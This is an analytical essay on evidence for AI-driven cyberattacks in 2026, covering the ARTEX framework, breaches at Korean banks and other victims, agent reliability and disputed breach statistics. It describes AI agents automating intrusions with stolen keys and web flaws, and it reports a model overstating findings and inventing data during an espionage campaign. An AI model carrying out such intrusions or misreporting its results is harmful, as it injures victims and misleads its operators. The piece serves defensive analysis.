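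The ARTEX attacks show that criminals can use AI to break into companies without the models AISI tested, which had their safeguards switched off. This is important evidence that attackers can use AI's capabilities, because a critic of the AISI results could reasonably reply that criminals don't have those models. Even tight restrictions on OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models will have little effect on attackers who are getting into companies with DeepSeek Flash, though the restrictions may still keep harder targets out of reach.

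*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) summarises Amazon's findings on ARTEX. In one campaign, attackers stole the keys that customers use to access paid AI models, then used them to run the agents that hunted for more keys, at the victims' expense. In another, attackers used live deepfake video to get past cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks. This was serious fraud, but it didn't involve exploiting a software flaw.

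Amazon's evidence is unusually direct. According to Moses, between 3 October and 5 November ARTEX agents sent the company's decoy sensors requests that included their operating memory, the record an agent keeps of its job. Amazon could read about the attackers' other operations in this record. Moses concluded that frameworks like ARTEX had gone from experiments to sustained operations with minimal human intervention.

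States use ARTEX too. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for breaking into American phone companies, and two whose names follow Microsoft's pattern for North Korea. Microsoft says the groups use ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as surveying networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications. They had skilled staff before ARTEX existed, so they seem to have adopted it to save time.

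### Banks in South Korea

The South Korean bank attacks are the best documented of the ARTEX cases. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that by 14 October the country's financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms, including four banks, four savings banks and two cryptocurrency businesses. The attackers obtained names, contact details and resident registration numbers, which South Koreans use as proof of identity. The regulator had found no evidence that they obtained account or card numbers. The FBI later gave a lower figure of about 67,000 people, possibly because it covered fewer of the breaches or counted people where the regulator counted records.

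CrowdStrike traced some of these attacks to a server in Hong Kong and another that hosted ARTEX. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the attacker mainly used a DeepSeek Flash model, and also ran the models GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code. Because Claude Code can run other companies' models, finding it on an attacker's machine doesn't show that the attacker used Claude for the hacking.

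The AI's contribution is also fairly clear. In an interview for *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026), CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers described the attacker as relatively unskilled. Asked what the AI had enabled this person to do, he answered, "All of it." The tools found and exploited the flaws in the websites, which used to take specialist knowledge. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but it also had the attacker's session records, so Meyers' opinion deserves more weight than most vendors' statements about AI.

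The attacker's identity is much less certain. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that he was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, because the prompts were in Chinese and he had asked where to sell stolen Korean data. The company also cited his use of ARTEX, a Chinese tool, but this is weak evidence because anyone could download it. In one session he asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher who had studied at a university in Guangdong. The details could be his own or invented.

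CrowdStrike's evidence also does not cover all 16 firms. The regulator described the AI's role as suspected and was still investigating whether one group was responsible. The safest conclusion is that an AI-driven attacker breached several South Korean financial institutions, and that similar attackers may have breached the other firms.

### Companies in Japan

The Japanese victims were not limited to finance, although news reports often mention Japanese financial institutions together with the Korean ones. EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) covers an investigation by GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, a Japanese security firm. GMO found ARTEX on a system that attackers had used against Japanese companies and linked about 20 targets to that system. It also identified six more sets of attack machines that used AI. Eight companies had disclosed leaks in September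 or October. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) places these companies in retail, logistics and finance.

GMO's finding is good evidence that somebody targeted Japanese companies with ARTEX, but weaker evidence that ARTEX caused any particular leak, because the attack may have failed or another intruder may have taken the data. The same caution applies to the total damage. *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) describes millions of exposed records amid a surge in AI-powered attacks. The Korean financial firms account for only about 100,000 of them, so most came from breaches where the evidence of AI use may be much weaker.

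### ConnectWise and the European Commission

ConnectWise sells software that IT contractors use to manage their customers' computers. Breaking into a supplier like this, known as a supply-chain attack, can give an attacker access to thousands of organisations at once. According to the FBI, attackers used ARTEX to compromise customers of the company's cloud backup service, which gave them access to more than 2,250 customer accounts further down the chain. They may not have taken data from all of them.

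Greig reports that Microsoft attributed the attack to Chinese state-backed actors. Microsoft sees a lot of attack traffic and has tracked such groups for years, so its attribution has some credibility, but outsiders can't check it as they could published session records.

In the European Commission case, a claim quickly went beyond the evidence for it. Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the Commission detected the first signs on 22 October and confirmed the attack on 19 November, after POLITICO reported it. The attack reportedly disrupted staff systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation.

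The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, so some of the disruption came from its own response to the attack. It notified the individuals affected, but found no evidence of a broad data breach affecting its staff and knew of no ransom demand. Its spokesperson described an "AI-generated cyber campaign" without naming the tool or the attackers. The claim that the attackers used ARTEX comes from POLITICO, which attributed it to CERT-EU, the team that handles cyberattacks on EU institutions. CERT-EU is well placed to know, but it has not published its evidence, and the investigation is still open.

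### How the attackers got in

Not all of these attacks exploited a vulnerability. The cases with a reasonably clear answer are these:

| Case | What the attackers used |
|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Flaws in internet-facing services, then passwords collected inside |
| Fortinet firewalls, early 2026 | Misconfiguration: management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords |
| Exploit reported by Google, May 2026 | A zero-day, which also required a valid password |
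| South Korean financial firms | Software flaws in websites |
| "ARTEX-Harvester", autumn 2026 | Stolen passwords and keys, then badly configured permissions |

How the attackers first got in is unclear for Taiwan, the Japanese companies and ConnectWise, and the European Commission has not disclosed it.

The South Korean attacker avoided the banks' core systems and got in through side systems, including a loan service for brokers and an app that employees used for work. Meyers told Moon that "poor hygiene" on these systems had let the attacks succeed. The regulator then inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130 of them, such as missing security updates and no round-the-clock monitoring. These sector-wide findings don't establish how the attacker got into any one bank.

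McCarthy and Ramati are tracking about a dozen campaigns, including one they call ARTEX-Harvester. They linked it, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. The operator tried stolen cloud keys, public sign-up pages, open storage folders and login systems in parallel. Requests to a single target came from more than 220 internet addresses. In the break-in the researchers describe in detail, the agents started with stolen credentials for a company's private code. They then used overly broad permissions to reach its cloud systems, where they collected more passwords and keys.

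Only the later steps of that break-in count as vulnerability exploitation, and attacks that combine exploitation with other methods seem to be common. According to the FBI, the ways ARTEX users gained access include flaws in website code, services that didn't require a password, weak administrator passwords and leaked credentials. An agent tries whatever might work, and using a stolen password is often quickest. Any total for "AI attacks" will therefore include many that did not depend on a vulnerability, and some, like the deepfake fraud, that were not break-ins.

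The published cases also include very few zero-days. The clearest example of attackers apparently using AI to create one is still the case Google reported in May. There is strong evidence that attackers use AI to exploit known kinds of flaws and careless configurations, but much weaker evidence that they use it to discover new flaws in well-defended software, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their best models.

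### The official warnings

At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge the NCSC had warned of. On 24 November, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving attack frameworks, mostly ARTEX. The NCSC named five others and expected the popular tools to keep changing. It attributed the rise largely to easily obtained frameworks, cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial models. It also said that the weaknesses involved were not new and that the current tools are noisy enough to detect.

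The NCSC handles serious incidents across the United Kingdom, so it sees more than any one company. But part of the rise may come from better recognition. After CrowdStrike and others published descriptions of ARTEX in October, victims knew what to look for in their records, so some attacks that would have been recorded as ordinary break-ins in August would have been counted as AI-assisted in November. Better recognition is unlikely to explain the whole rise, given the size and speed of the ARTEX campaigns.

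Wiz has seen an increase similar to the NCSC's. It linked nine incidents in October to AI agents, and McCarthy and Ramati report that companies disclosed another twenty in the following three weeks. Requests to Wiz's incident response team tripled. Wiz sells security services and tends to hear from companies that are already in trouble, so these figures are a poor guide to how common the attacks are overall.

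On 5 December, the FBI issued a notice extending its November alert from ARTEX to AI attack frameworks in general. According to the notice, attackers have used such frameworks since at least October in campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The FBI describes ARTEX as "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks.

The notice uses the term "SI", for "super intelligence", which US agencies now use to mean AI (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The term doesn't imply that the attackers have systems more intelligent than people, and the most common model in the ARTEX attacks is a cheap one.

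Constantin also points out that the notice names no victims. It does list 102 internet addresses that the FBI links to the attacks, which companies can check against their own records. The FBI cautions that an address may since have passed to an innocent user. Critics had said that Anthropic's report a year earlier lacked this kind of detail.

ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) reports an FBI official's view that ARTEX had no apparent connection with several disruptions in mid-November. These included problems on the National Security Agency's internal network, banking outages at JPMorgan Chase and the failure of Microsoft Outlook.

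## Does unreliability keep the risk hypothetical?

AI agents fail often, but their failures protect some targets much better than others. An unreliable agent may well fail to break into a specific organisation that monitors its network. Unreliability gives much less protection to the thousands of organisations that an attacker can try one after another.

### The case that AI is too unreliable

A sceptic can accept every benchmark result and still argue that AI systems fail too often or cost too much to put defenders in danger. Plenty of evidence supports this view.

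AI models report things that aren't true. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) acknowledges that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They got into only a handful of their roughly 30 targets.

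Models also fail at most hard tasks. Ordinary defences stopped most of Mythos Preview's exploits in ExploitGym, and GPT-6 Astra couldn't solve most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges. Even a working exploit may be of no use to a criminal. In *AI Hype vs. Reality*, Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, counts nearly 50,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 and only 446 that it saw attackers exploit, which is less than 1%. Many of the others were hard to reach, hard to turn into an attack or not worth the effort.

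Results also vary from run to run. Even the best model in May 2026 failed four of its ten attempts at The Last Ones, the easier of AISI's simulated company networks.

Companies that tried the new models that month found that the models worked best with an experienced researcher in charge. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* collects several of their accounts. The security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs in its products, compared with its usual five to ten a month, but about 30% of the models' reports were false. The networking equipment maker Cisco wrote that models make plausible claims that are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". XBOW, a start-up that sells AI penetration testing, found Mythos very good at reading source code but less good at confirming that an exploit worked.

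Some warnings about AI attacks also assume a skilled operator. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, linked the risk of large-scale exploitation to AI used by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals".

Finally, Martin reports that the NCSC considers the current attack frameworks easy to detect. They search exhaustively and very fast, so they leave a lot of traces.

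If all this is right, an attacker who relies on AI needs an expert to sort true results from false ones and may get caught in the meantime. AI would then help people who could already break in work faster, but it would add little new danger.

### What a 5% success rate means

An agent that usually fails can still be likely to break in if it tries many times. Suppose an agent breaks into a company in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 50 attempts on one company all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of getting in at least once.

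However, the same 5% could also arise if one company in twenty has a weakness that the agent always finds and the other nineteen have none that it can use. In that case, an attacker who makes 50 attempts on a randomly chosen company still has only a 5% chance of succeeding, the same as with one attempt.

There are also cases in between. For example, the agent might succeed in half its attempts to break into one company in ten and never break into the rest. The table compares the three cases, and its last two columns show expected numbers of companies.

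| What lies behind the 5% | Chance of breaking into one random company in 50 attempts | Break-ins at 1,000 companies, one attempt each | Break-ins at 1,000 companies, 50 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt on every company has a 5% chance | 92% | 50 | 923 |
| One company in ten falls half the time, the rest never | 10% | 50 | 100 |
| One company in twenty falls every time, the rest never | 5% | 50 | 50 |

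An attacker who wants one particular company's secrets has a 5% to 92% chance of success, depending on why the agent fails. Most criminals who want money care little whose it is, and an attacker who will rob anyone gets about 50 victims from the first thousand attempts in all three cases. Unreliability therefore protects a chosen target more than it protects potential victims as a whole.

The attempts also have to be cheap for this to work. Zorz gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000, or about $3,400 for each of the 50 break-ins. That is probably too expensive for stealing a small shop's customer list but cheap for extorting a hospital. Criminals mostly use cheaper models, and some pay nothing because they use stolen access.

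### Do the same targets keep failing?

The Firefox experiment by Xiao and colleagues is the best evidence on whether failures are independent. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the 18 flaws in all 50 trials.

If the model had the same chance of success on every flaw, it would need to succeed in about 98% of trials to produce seven perfect scores out of 18. At that rate, the chance of failing three times in a row on a given flaw would be about 1 in 125,000. But in the researchers' earlier test, with three trials per flaw, Mythos Preview failed all three on four of the 18. So the flaws must differ a lot in difficulty, and the model's failures are concentrated on the hard ones.

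These trials measured crashes, which are easier to produce than full exploits, but the results for exploits are similar. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits in April used the same two bugs. The pattern may also hold for attacks on whole networks, since AISI reports that two models solved Zero Energy in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. If luck played a large part, at least one of the three models would probably have had mixed results.

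Luck still matters in some cases. Mythos Preview failed at least once on each of the other 11 Firefox flaws, and the results on AISI's easier ranges were mixed. A model that takes over a network in three of ten attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Real agents are between the top and bottom rows of the table, probably closer to the bottom.

This helps a well-run company, because an attacker can't get past its defences by running the same model again. But the protection lasts only until a better model comes out. Zero Energy would have kept out OpenAI's best public model in July 2026 but not its successor in September.

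Models are also becoming more consistent. AISI's February estimate of how fast models are progressing to longer cyber tasks was based on tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security, so it reflects more than lucky successes. An attacker who found these tools too erratic a year ago might find them reliable enough now.

### Why attackers can live with errors

Attackers can tolerate a model's errors because software can usually check whether an exploit has worked, as it did in the Windows tests by Xiao and colleagues. A model could fail a hundred times without anyone having to review the failed attempts.

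Attackers can check exploits the same way, at least for software they can get a copy of. Their failed attempts happen on their own computers, where defenders can't see them. An attacker can use an assistant that is wrong nineteen times out of twenty, which a doctor or an engineer couldn't, because the failures do little harm to the attacker, who can tell which attempt succeeded.

Many of Claude's false reports in 2025 were also easy to catch, since an invented password fails as soon as somebody tries it. In Anthropic's example timings, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. For a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. At ten minutes per review, one person can do six reviews an hour. If five of the six leads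 were worthless, the attacker would still have one real lead every hour.

Some errors are harder to notice. An agent that has broken into a decoy server gets no message saying the server is a decoy, and a model that misjudges which files are valuable may leave the best ones behind. Checking is also riskier when attackers have to do it on the victim's own systems, for example because the target is an unusual website they can't copy.

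Mistakes generally hurt defenders more than attackers. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's David Chismon warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose agent crashes a stranger's server may lose one opportunity, but a defending agent that wrongly shuts down the payroll system harms its own organization as an attack would.

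### How much skill an attacker needs

Lee Klarich, Palo Alto's chief product officer, told Axios that attackers won't have the same trouble with these models as the companies testing them, because attackers are experts at exploiting software. His argument applies only to people who can already hack, since a model that needs an expert's guidance still wouldn't turn a novice into an attacker.

The autumn's attacks are better evidence about novices. The relatively unskilled attacker behind the South Korean bank breaches didn't need to know how to steer a model through an intrusion, because ARTEX's developer had already built that knowledge into the framework. Once one person has done this work, others can copy the result.

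Software can also supply much of the guidance that companies described in May. Cisco got better results when it instructed its systems to make checkable claims and then check them. Palo Alto's false positive rate fell as the company trained the model on the environment it was searching. An outside attacker would find Palo Alto's method harder to copy because it requires inside knowledge of the target. These companies also sell security products and expertise, so they have some interest in concluding that a model isn't enough on its own.

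Recorded Future wrote, soon after the Mythos announcement, that the tools did not yet allow "frictionless, low-skill exploitation at scale". The South Korean and Fortinet cases suggest that this is no longer true of badly protected systems, but it still seems true of well-protected ones. The Fortinet attacker gave up on well-defended networks, and there are hardly any public cases of criminals using AI to create zero-day exploits. Skill now seems to matter less for whether an attacker can break in anywhere than for which targets they can reach.

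### When a failed attempt gives the attacker away

Repeated attempts are much less useful if each failure might get the attacker caught. In the best case for the attacker, every attempt has an independent chance of success, p, of 5%. But defenders may notice some failed attempts and lock the attacker out for good. If d is the chance that a failed attempt leads to a lockout, the attacker's chance of ever getting in is p / (p + (1 − p)d).

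If defenders never react, an attacker who makes up to 50 attempts gets in 92% of the time. That rate falls only to 80% if defenders react to one failed attempt in a hundred, but to 34% if they react to one in ten and just under 10% if they react to half. Defenders can therefore miss most attempts and still keep the attacker out most of the time.

The agents' tendency to set off alarms therefore matters. Even GPT-6 Astra evaded detection in only about half of Irregular's short tests. But an alarm helps only if somebody acts on it quickly and effectively. At least two of the organisations that Claude broke into during Anthropic's tests noticed nothing. In the fastest ARTEX intrusions, the attackers had administrator-level access in under three hours, so responding on Monday morning to an alert from Saturday night may be too late. It is also hard to lock out an operator who sends requests from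 more than 220 internet addresses, as the one behind ARTEX-Harvester did.

These frameworks may also become less noisy. Martin quotes a warning from the NCSC's guide to defending against them, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, that detection may become harder "if future frameworks prioritise stealth". Current frameworks come from penetration testing, where testers usually have permission and so have less reason to hide. Their noisiness may therefore be partly a design choice, and criminals have a strong incentive to change it.

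### Tests against active defenders

Most published tests, including AISI's, had no active defenders, so they leave this question open. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of AI agents in simulated attacks, identifies how agents perform against defenders who respond as a critical gap in the evidence.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tried to fill part of this gap. They ran an AI attacker on several simulated networks, first alone and then against AI defenders that could fix weaknesses, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack. They tested one defender at a bottleneck in the network, one on every machine, and a single defender with full control of all the machines.

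The attacker's success rate ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders, depending on the set of networks, and from 0% to 55% with them. On two test networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the attacker captured every target when there were no defenders and none against the most effective arrangement of defenders. On a simulated military intelligence network, it took over all 16 machines when unopposed and none against a defender. On a simulated company network, the defender didn't stop the attacker, but it cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its former speed.

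The researchers also tried a smaller model as the defender. On the company network, it detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger Opus 4.6 and removed malware that Opus 4.6 had left in place. But it failed to replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out of a system. Because of these mistakes, the quick detection did little good, and the attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

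These results show that an active defender can make an enormous difference, but they probably overstate how well defence would work in practice. The defenders could change anything on the networks because there were no real employees or customers to disrupt, and few companies would give an AI agent that freedom. Some of the benefit came from closing weaknesses rather than catching the intruder. Sessions on the two test networks lasted only an hour, so an attacker that just needed more time counted as beaten. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, and others work for the supplier of the military and company networks. The results came out in April 2026, before the Astra models existed.

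Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that such contests will stay balanced because attackers and defenders can both use better models. That may be true in a simulation that gives both sides the same freedom, but if Chismon's warning is right, real defenders will probably benefit more slowly than attackers.

### Attacks that leave no room for error

Some attacks give the attacker only one chance. A criminal may have a single opportunity to send a malicious file to a particular executive, or may be using a zero-day that will stop working once the software's maker learns about it. If the exploit crashes the program instead of taking it over, the victim may investigate and the opportunity is gone. Because the attacker can't retry, an exploit that works half the time leaves a 50% chance that the attack fails, although an attacker with a copy of the software can reduce that risk by testing the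 exploit on it first.

Spies often need to stay hidden for months after they get in, and small risks add up. An agent with a 1% chance of giving itself away each day would have about a 16% chance of remaining undetected for 180 days. But the AI doesn't have to do this part. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers appear to have handed their access to other teams for longer operations once the first break-in had achieved its aims. They could use Claude where its mistakes mattered less and leave the more delicate work to people.

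Attackers also have little room for error with industrial control systems. An attacker who wants to control a water pump precisely can rarely practise on a copy of the plant, and a wrong command may stop the equipment and alert the engineers. Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated industrial system in three of ten attempts, but a real plant wouldn't reset after each failure.

Mistakes protect such a plant only from an attacker who needs precision, though. An attacker who wants disruption may be satisfied with a crash, and an accidental crash does the same damage as a deliberate one. Xiao and colleagues point out that industrial and medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows, so known flaws can stay unpatched for a long time. This gives attackers more time to try.

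In November 2026, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement warned that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Some may target ordinary office computers at energy or water companies, where an unreliable agent can fail many times and keep trying before it gets near the machinery.

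## Does AI add to the harm, or only speed up familiar attacks?

AI has probably added to the harm attackers do, at least since September 2026, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much. The statistics people most often cite as proof mainly cover 2025, before ARTEX existed, and some don't measure AI's effect.

### The "nothing new" argument

A sceptic can accept that criminals use AI successfully and still doubt that it makes much difference. The best support for this view comes from the NCSC, which takes the risks of AI seriously. Martin quotes its statement of 24 November that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The NCSC added that the agents' tools give attackers nothing they couldn't already get, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. According to its annual report, even state-backed hackers often exploit flaws the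 victim could have patched.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches, according to *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of its annual report (Kutscher, 2026). Most successful intrusions, Kutscher writes, "still stem from fundamental human and systemic failures". theCUBE Research notes that fewer than 2.5% of the observations of AI-assisted malware development in Verizon's breach data involved less common techniques with few earlier examples.

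On this view, a company with an unpatched server and a default password is at risk today, but it was already at risk in 2019, so AI didn't create the risk. The company should fix the server whether or not its attackers use AI.

The advice is right, but the argument doesn't show that AI adds no harm. A break-in requires a weakness and somebody who finds it and thinks it's worth exploiting. AI makes it more likely that somebody will find a weakness that good practice would have removed, so a break-in can be both preventable and due to AI.

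The NCSC accepts this too, and warned in the same statement that attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. Martin reported earlier in November that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expected more incidents because attackers can exploit long-tolerated flaws at a much larger scale.

AI can also let attackers carry out familiar kinds of attack that were previously beyond their skill. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, quotes the FBI's view that the framework lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. The South Korean bank attacks used familiar kinds of flaws, but CrowdStrike's account suggests that the attacker couldn't have exploited them without AI.

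### How cheaper attacks create new victims

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of breaking into a randomly chosen small business and would make $5,000 from each success. Each attempt then brings in $100 on average. If an attempt takes a skilled person a day and costs $400, the attacker loses an average of $300 and has no financial reason to target small businesses. If an agent can make the same attempt for $10, the attacker makes an average profit of $90.

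Across 10,000 such businesses, that means about 200 break-ins that would not have been worth attempting before. The victims may have had the same weaknesses for years, and each could have prevented the attack.

Now suppose that a break-in at a large company would bring in $500,000. With the same 2% chance of success, an attempt is worth $10,000, so it was already worthwhile at $400. AI saves the attacker $390, but it creates more victims only if a shortage of skilled attackers was protecting some of these companies, which seems likely.

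AI should therefore add the most harm where attacks used to take more effort than they were worth, including in neglected parts of large organisations. In the alert that Stanton describes, the FBI warns that ARTEX can find and exploit supplier portals, employee apps and old services that get less security attention than a company's main products.

A faster attack adds a victim only if the company would otherwise have patched in time. Suppose AI lets an attacker reach two companies on day 10 instead of day 30. If one would have patched on day 20, it is a new victim, but if the other would never have patched, AI has only brought its break-in forward by 20 days. The added harm depends on how many companies would otherwise have patched in time, as well as on how much faster attackers have become.

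### What "minus seven days" measures

Mandiant's estimate that the average time to exploit was minus seven days in 2025 is probably the best-known statistic about faster attacks. Mandiant's data do not prove that AI made attacks faster than patches, contrary to the title of Analytics Drift's article *AI Made Cyberattacks Faster Than Patches. Mandiant's Data Proves It*.

Mandiant measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation, whether the exploitation came before or after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The average includes only vulnerabilities that Mandiant knows attackers have exploited, which leaves out the great majority.

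The average combines zero-days with N-days, which are distinguished here by the date of the first attack. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of zero-days (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts only flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. Under that definition, the time is negative for every zero-day and for no N-day.

An AI model that turns published patches into exploits can shorten the N-day times, but it can't make them negative, because it has no patch to study until the software maker publishes one. (Firefox is a partial exception, since Mozilla publishes the code of a fix before it releases the repaired browser.) The average can be negative only if attackers exploit enough zero-days, or exploit them long enough before the patch.

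The table shows a made-up set of ten exploited flaws and some ways in which the average could fall.

| What changes | Zero-days | N-days | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5, exploited 30 days before the patch | 5, exploited 20 days after the patch | −5 days |
| Zero-days make up more of the total | 6, exploited 30 days before | 4, exploited 20 days after | −10 days |
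| Zero-day attacks start earlier | 5, exploited 40 days before | 5, exploited 20 days after | −10 days |
| Attackers use patches faster | 5, exploited 30 days before | 5, exploited 10 days after | −10 days |

The average falls by five days in every row, but attackers get faster at using patches to develop attacks only in the last row. Zero-day attacks could also appear earlier because software makers released patches later. If a maker takes ten days longer to release a patch, an attack on the same date counts as ten days earlier.

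AI could contribute to any of these changes, because it can also find zero-days. But Google's counts had not surged by the end of 2025. Charrier and colleagues report 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 that Google had seen for several years. These counts include only zero-days that someone detected and disclosed, so the true numbers are higher and could have followed a different trend.

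### An older trend

Attackers were getting faster long before AI agents could write useful exploits. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* gives Mandiant's average time to exploit a flaw as 63 days for 2018–19, 44 days for 2020 to early 2021 and 32 days for 2021–22. Zero-days made up 61% of exploited flaws before the last drop and 62% after it, so a change in their share can't explain much of that drop.

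In 2023 the average time to exploit fell to five days. This time the mix of zero-days and N-days did change, with zero-days making up 97 of the 138 exploited flaws (70%). Help Net Security attributes the fall partly to this change and partly to faster exploitation of N-days. Mandiant also excluded 15 outliers from that average. Including them would have raised it to 47 days, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*.

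Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the later averages as minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025. Without separate figures for N-days, these averages don't show whether attackers used patches faster in 2025 than in 2023.

Charrier and colleagues observed a shrinking gap between the disclosure of N-days and their widespread exploitation by Chinese-linked groups. They suggest that these groups have become better at developing exploits and sharing them with each other. AI may have helped with the development, but groups don't need it to share a finished exploit.

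Criminals can speed up their attacks greatly without AI. The median time between one group breaking into a network and passing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the groups now work together more closely, so the first group often installs the second's software during the original break-in.

### What Verizon's 31% measures

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 31% of breaches started with the exploitation of a software vulnerability, up from 20% the previous year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Exploitation overtook stolen credentials in the 2026 report for the first time in its 19-year history.

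The 31% figure is the share of breaches that began with vulnerability exploitation, whether or not AI was involved. But Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), presented it as the share that start this way "in an AI world". Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* then called these breaches "AI-related" in its headline. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* and ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) made the same mistake, crediting AI with a role in 31% of recent breaches.

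Verizon acknowledges in its press release that the data predate the latest frontier models. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the period as November 2024 to October 2025. That period includes the Claude campaigns of 2025 but ends about nine months before ARTEX came out.

Verizon's researchers attributed the rise more to organisations falling behind on patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that the median time to patch grew by 11 days. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports a rise from 32 to 43 days but calls it a mean. "Median" is probably correct, because Tenable contributed data to Verizon's report. The typical organisation also had about 50% more critical vulnerabilities to deal with than the year before.

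AI could make this backlog worse even if no attacker uses AI. If AI helps researchers find more flaws and software makers release more patches, defenders have more patches to install, and each one may wait longer. This seems a more plausible explanation for a backlog in 2026, when Anthropic and others were reporting thousands of flaws, than for the one in Verizon's data from 2025.

The share of breaches that start with an exploit can also rise without any increase in exploitation. If 200 of 1,000 breaches start with an exploit, the share is 20%. If the other 800 fall to 445 because companies protect their passwords better, the same 200 make up 31%. The share of breaches that began with stolen credentials fell in Verizon's report, which may explain some of the rise.

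The change looks less dramatic in Mandiant's data. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts exploits at 32% of intrusions in 2025, very close to Verizon's figure, but they had been the most common way in for six years running. Mandiant uses its own investigations, while Verizon combines data from many organisations.

In a passage that Devdiscourse quotes, Verizon describes AI's main impact as "currently operational", meaning that attackers use it to automate and scale up techniques defenders already know how to detect. But Verizon also warns that AI has cut the time defenders have to respond from months to hours.

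Anthropic, which supplied some of Verizon's AI data, is more worried. It examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that attackers were using AI in later, more complex stages of their operations. This is good evidence of what the attackers used Claude for, but it doesn't show how many of their victims would have escaped if they hadn't used Claude. Anthropic also studied only the banned accounts for which it had enough detail.

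### Other ways of counting exploited flaws

VulnCheck measures timing from the day a vulnerability's CVE, its entry in the main public catalogue, is published. Its figures, quoted by Recorded Future, show that attackers exploited nearly 29% of 2025's known exploited vulnerabilities on or before that day, slightly more than in 2024. A patch and a CVE entry can come out on different days, so this share isn't comparable with the share of zero-days in Mandiant's data. Recorded Future says AI's precise effect on exploitation timelines is hard to quantify.

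Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication until CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. The median fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days in a year, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5. Faster attacks could explain the drop, but so could quicker updates to the list. A few old flaws can also raise the mean far above the median.

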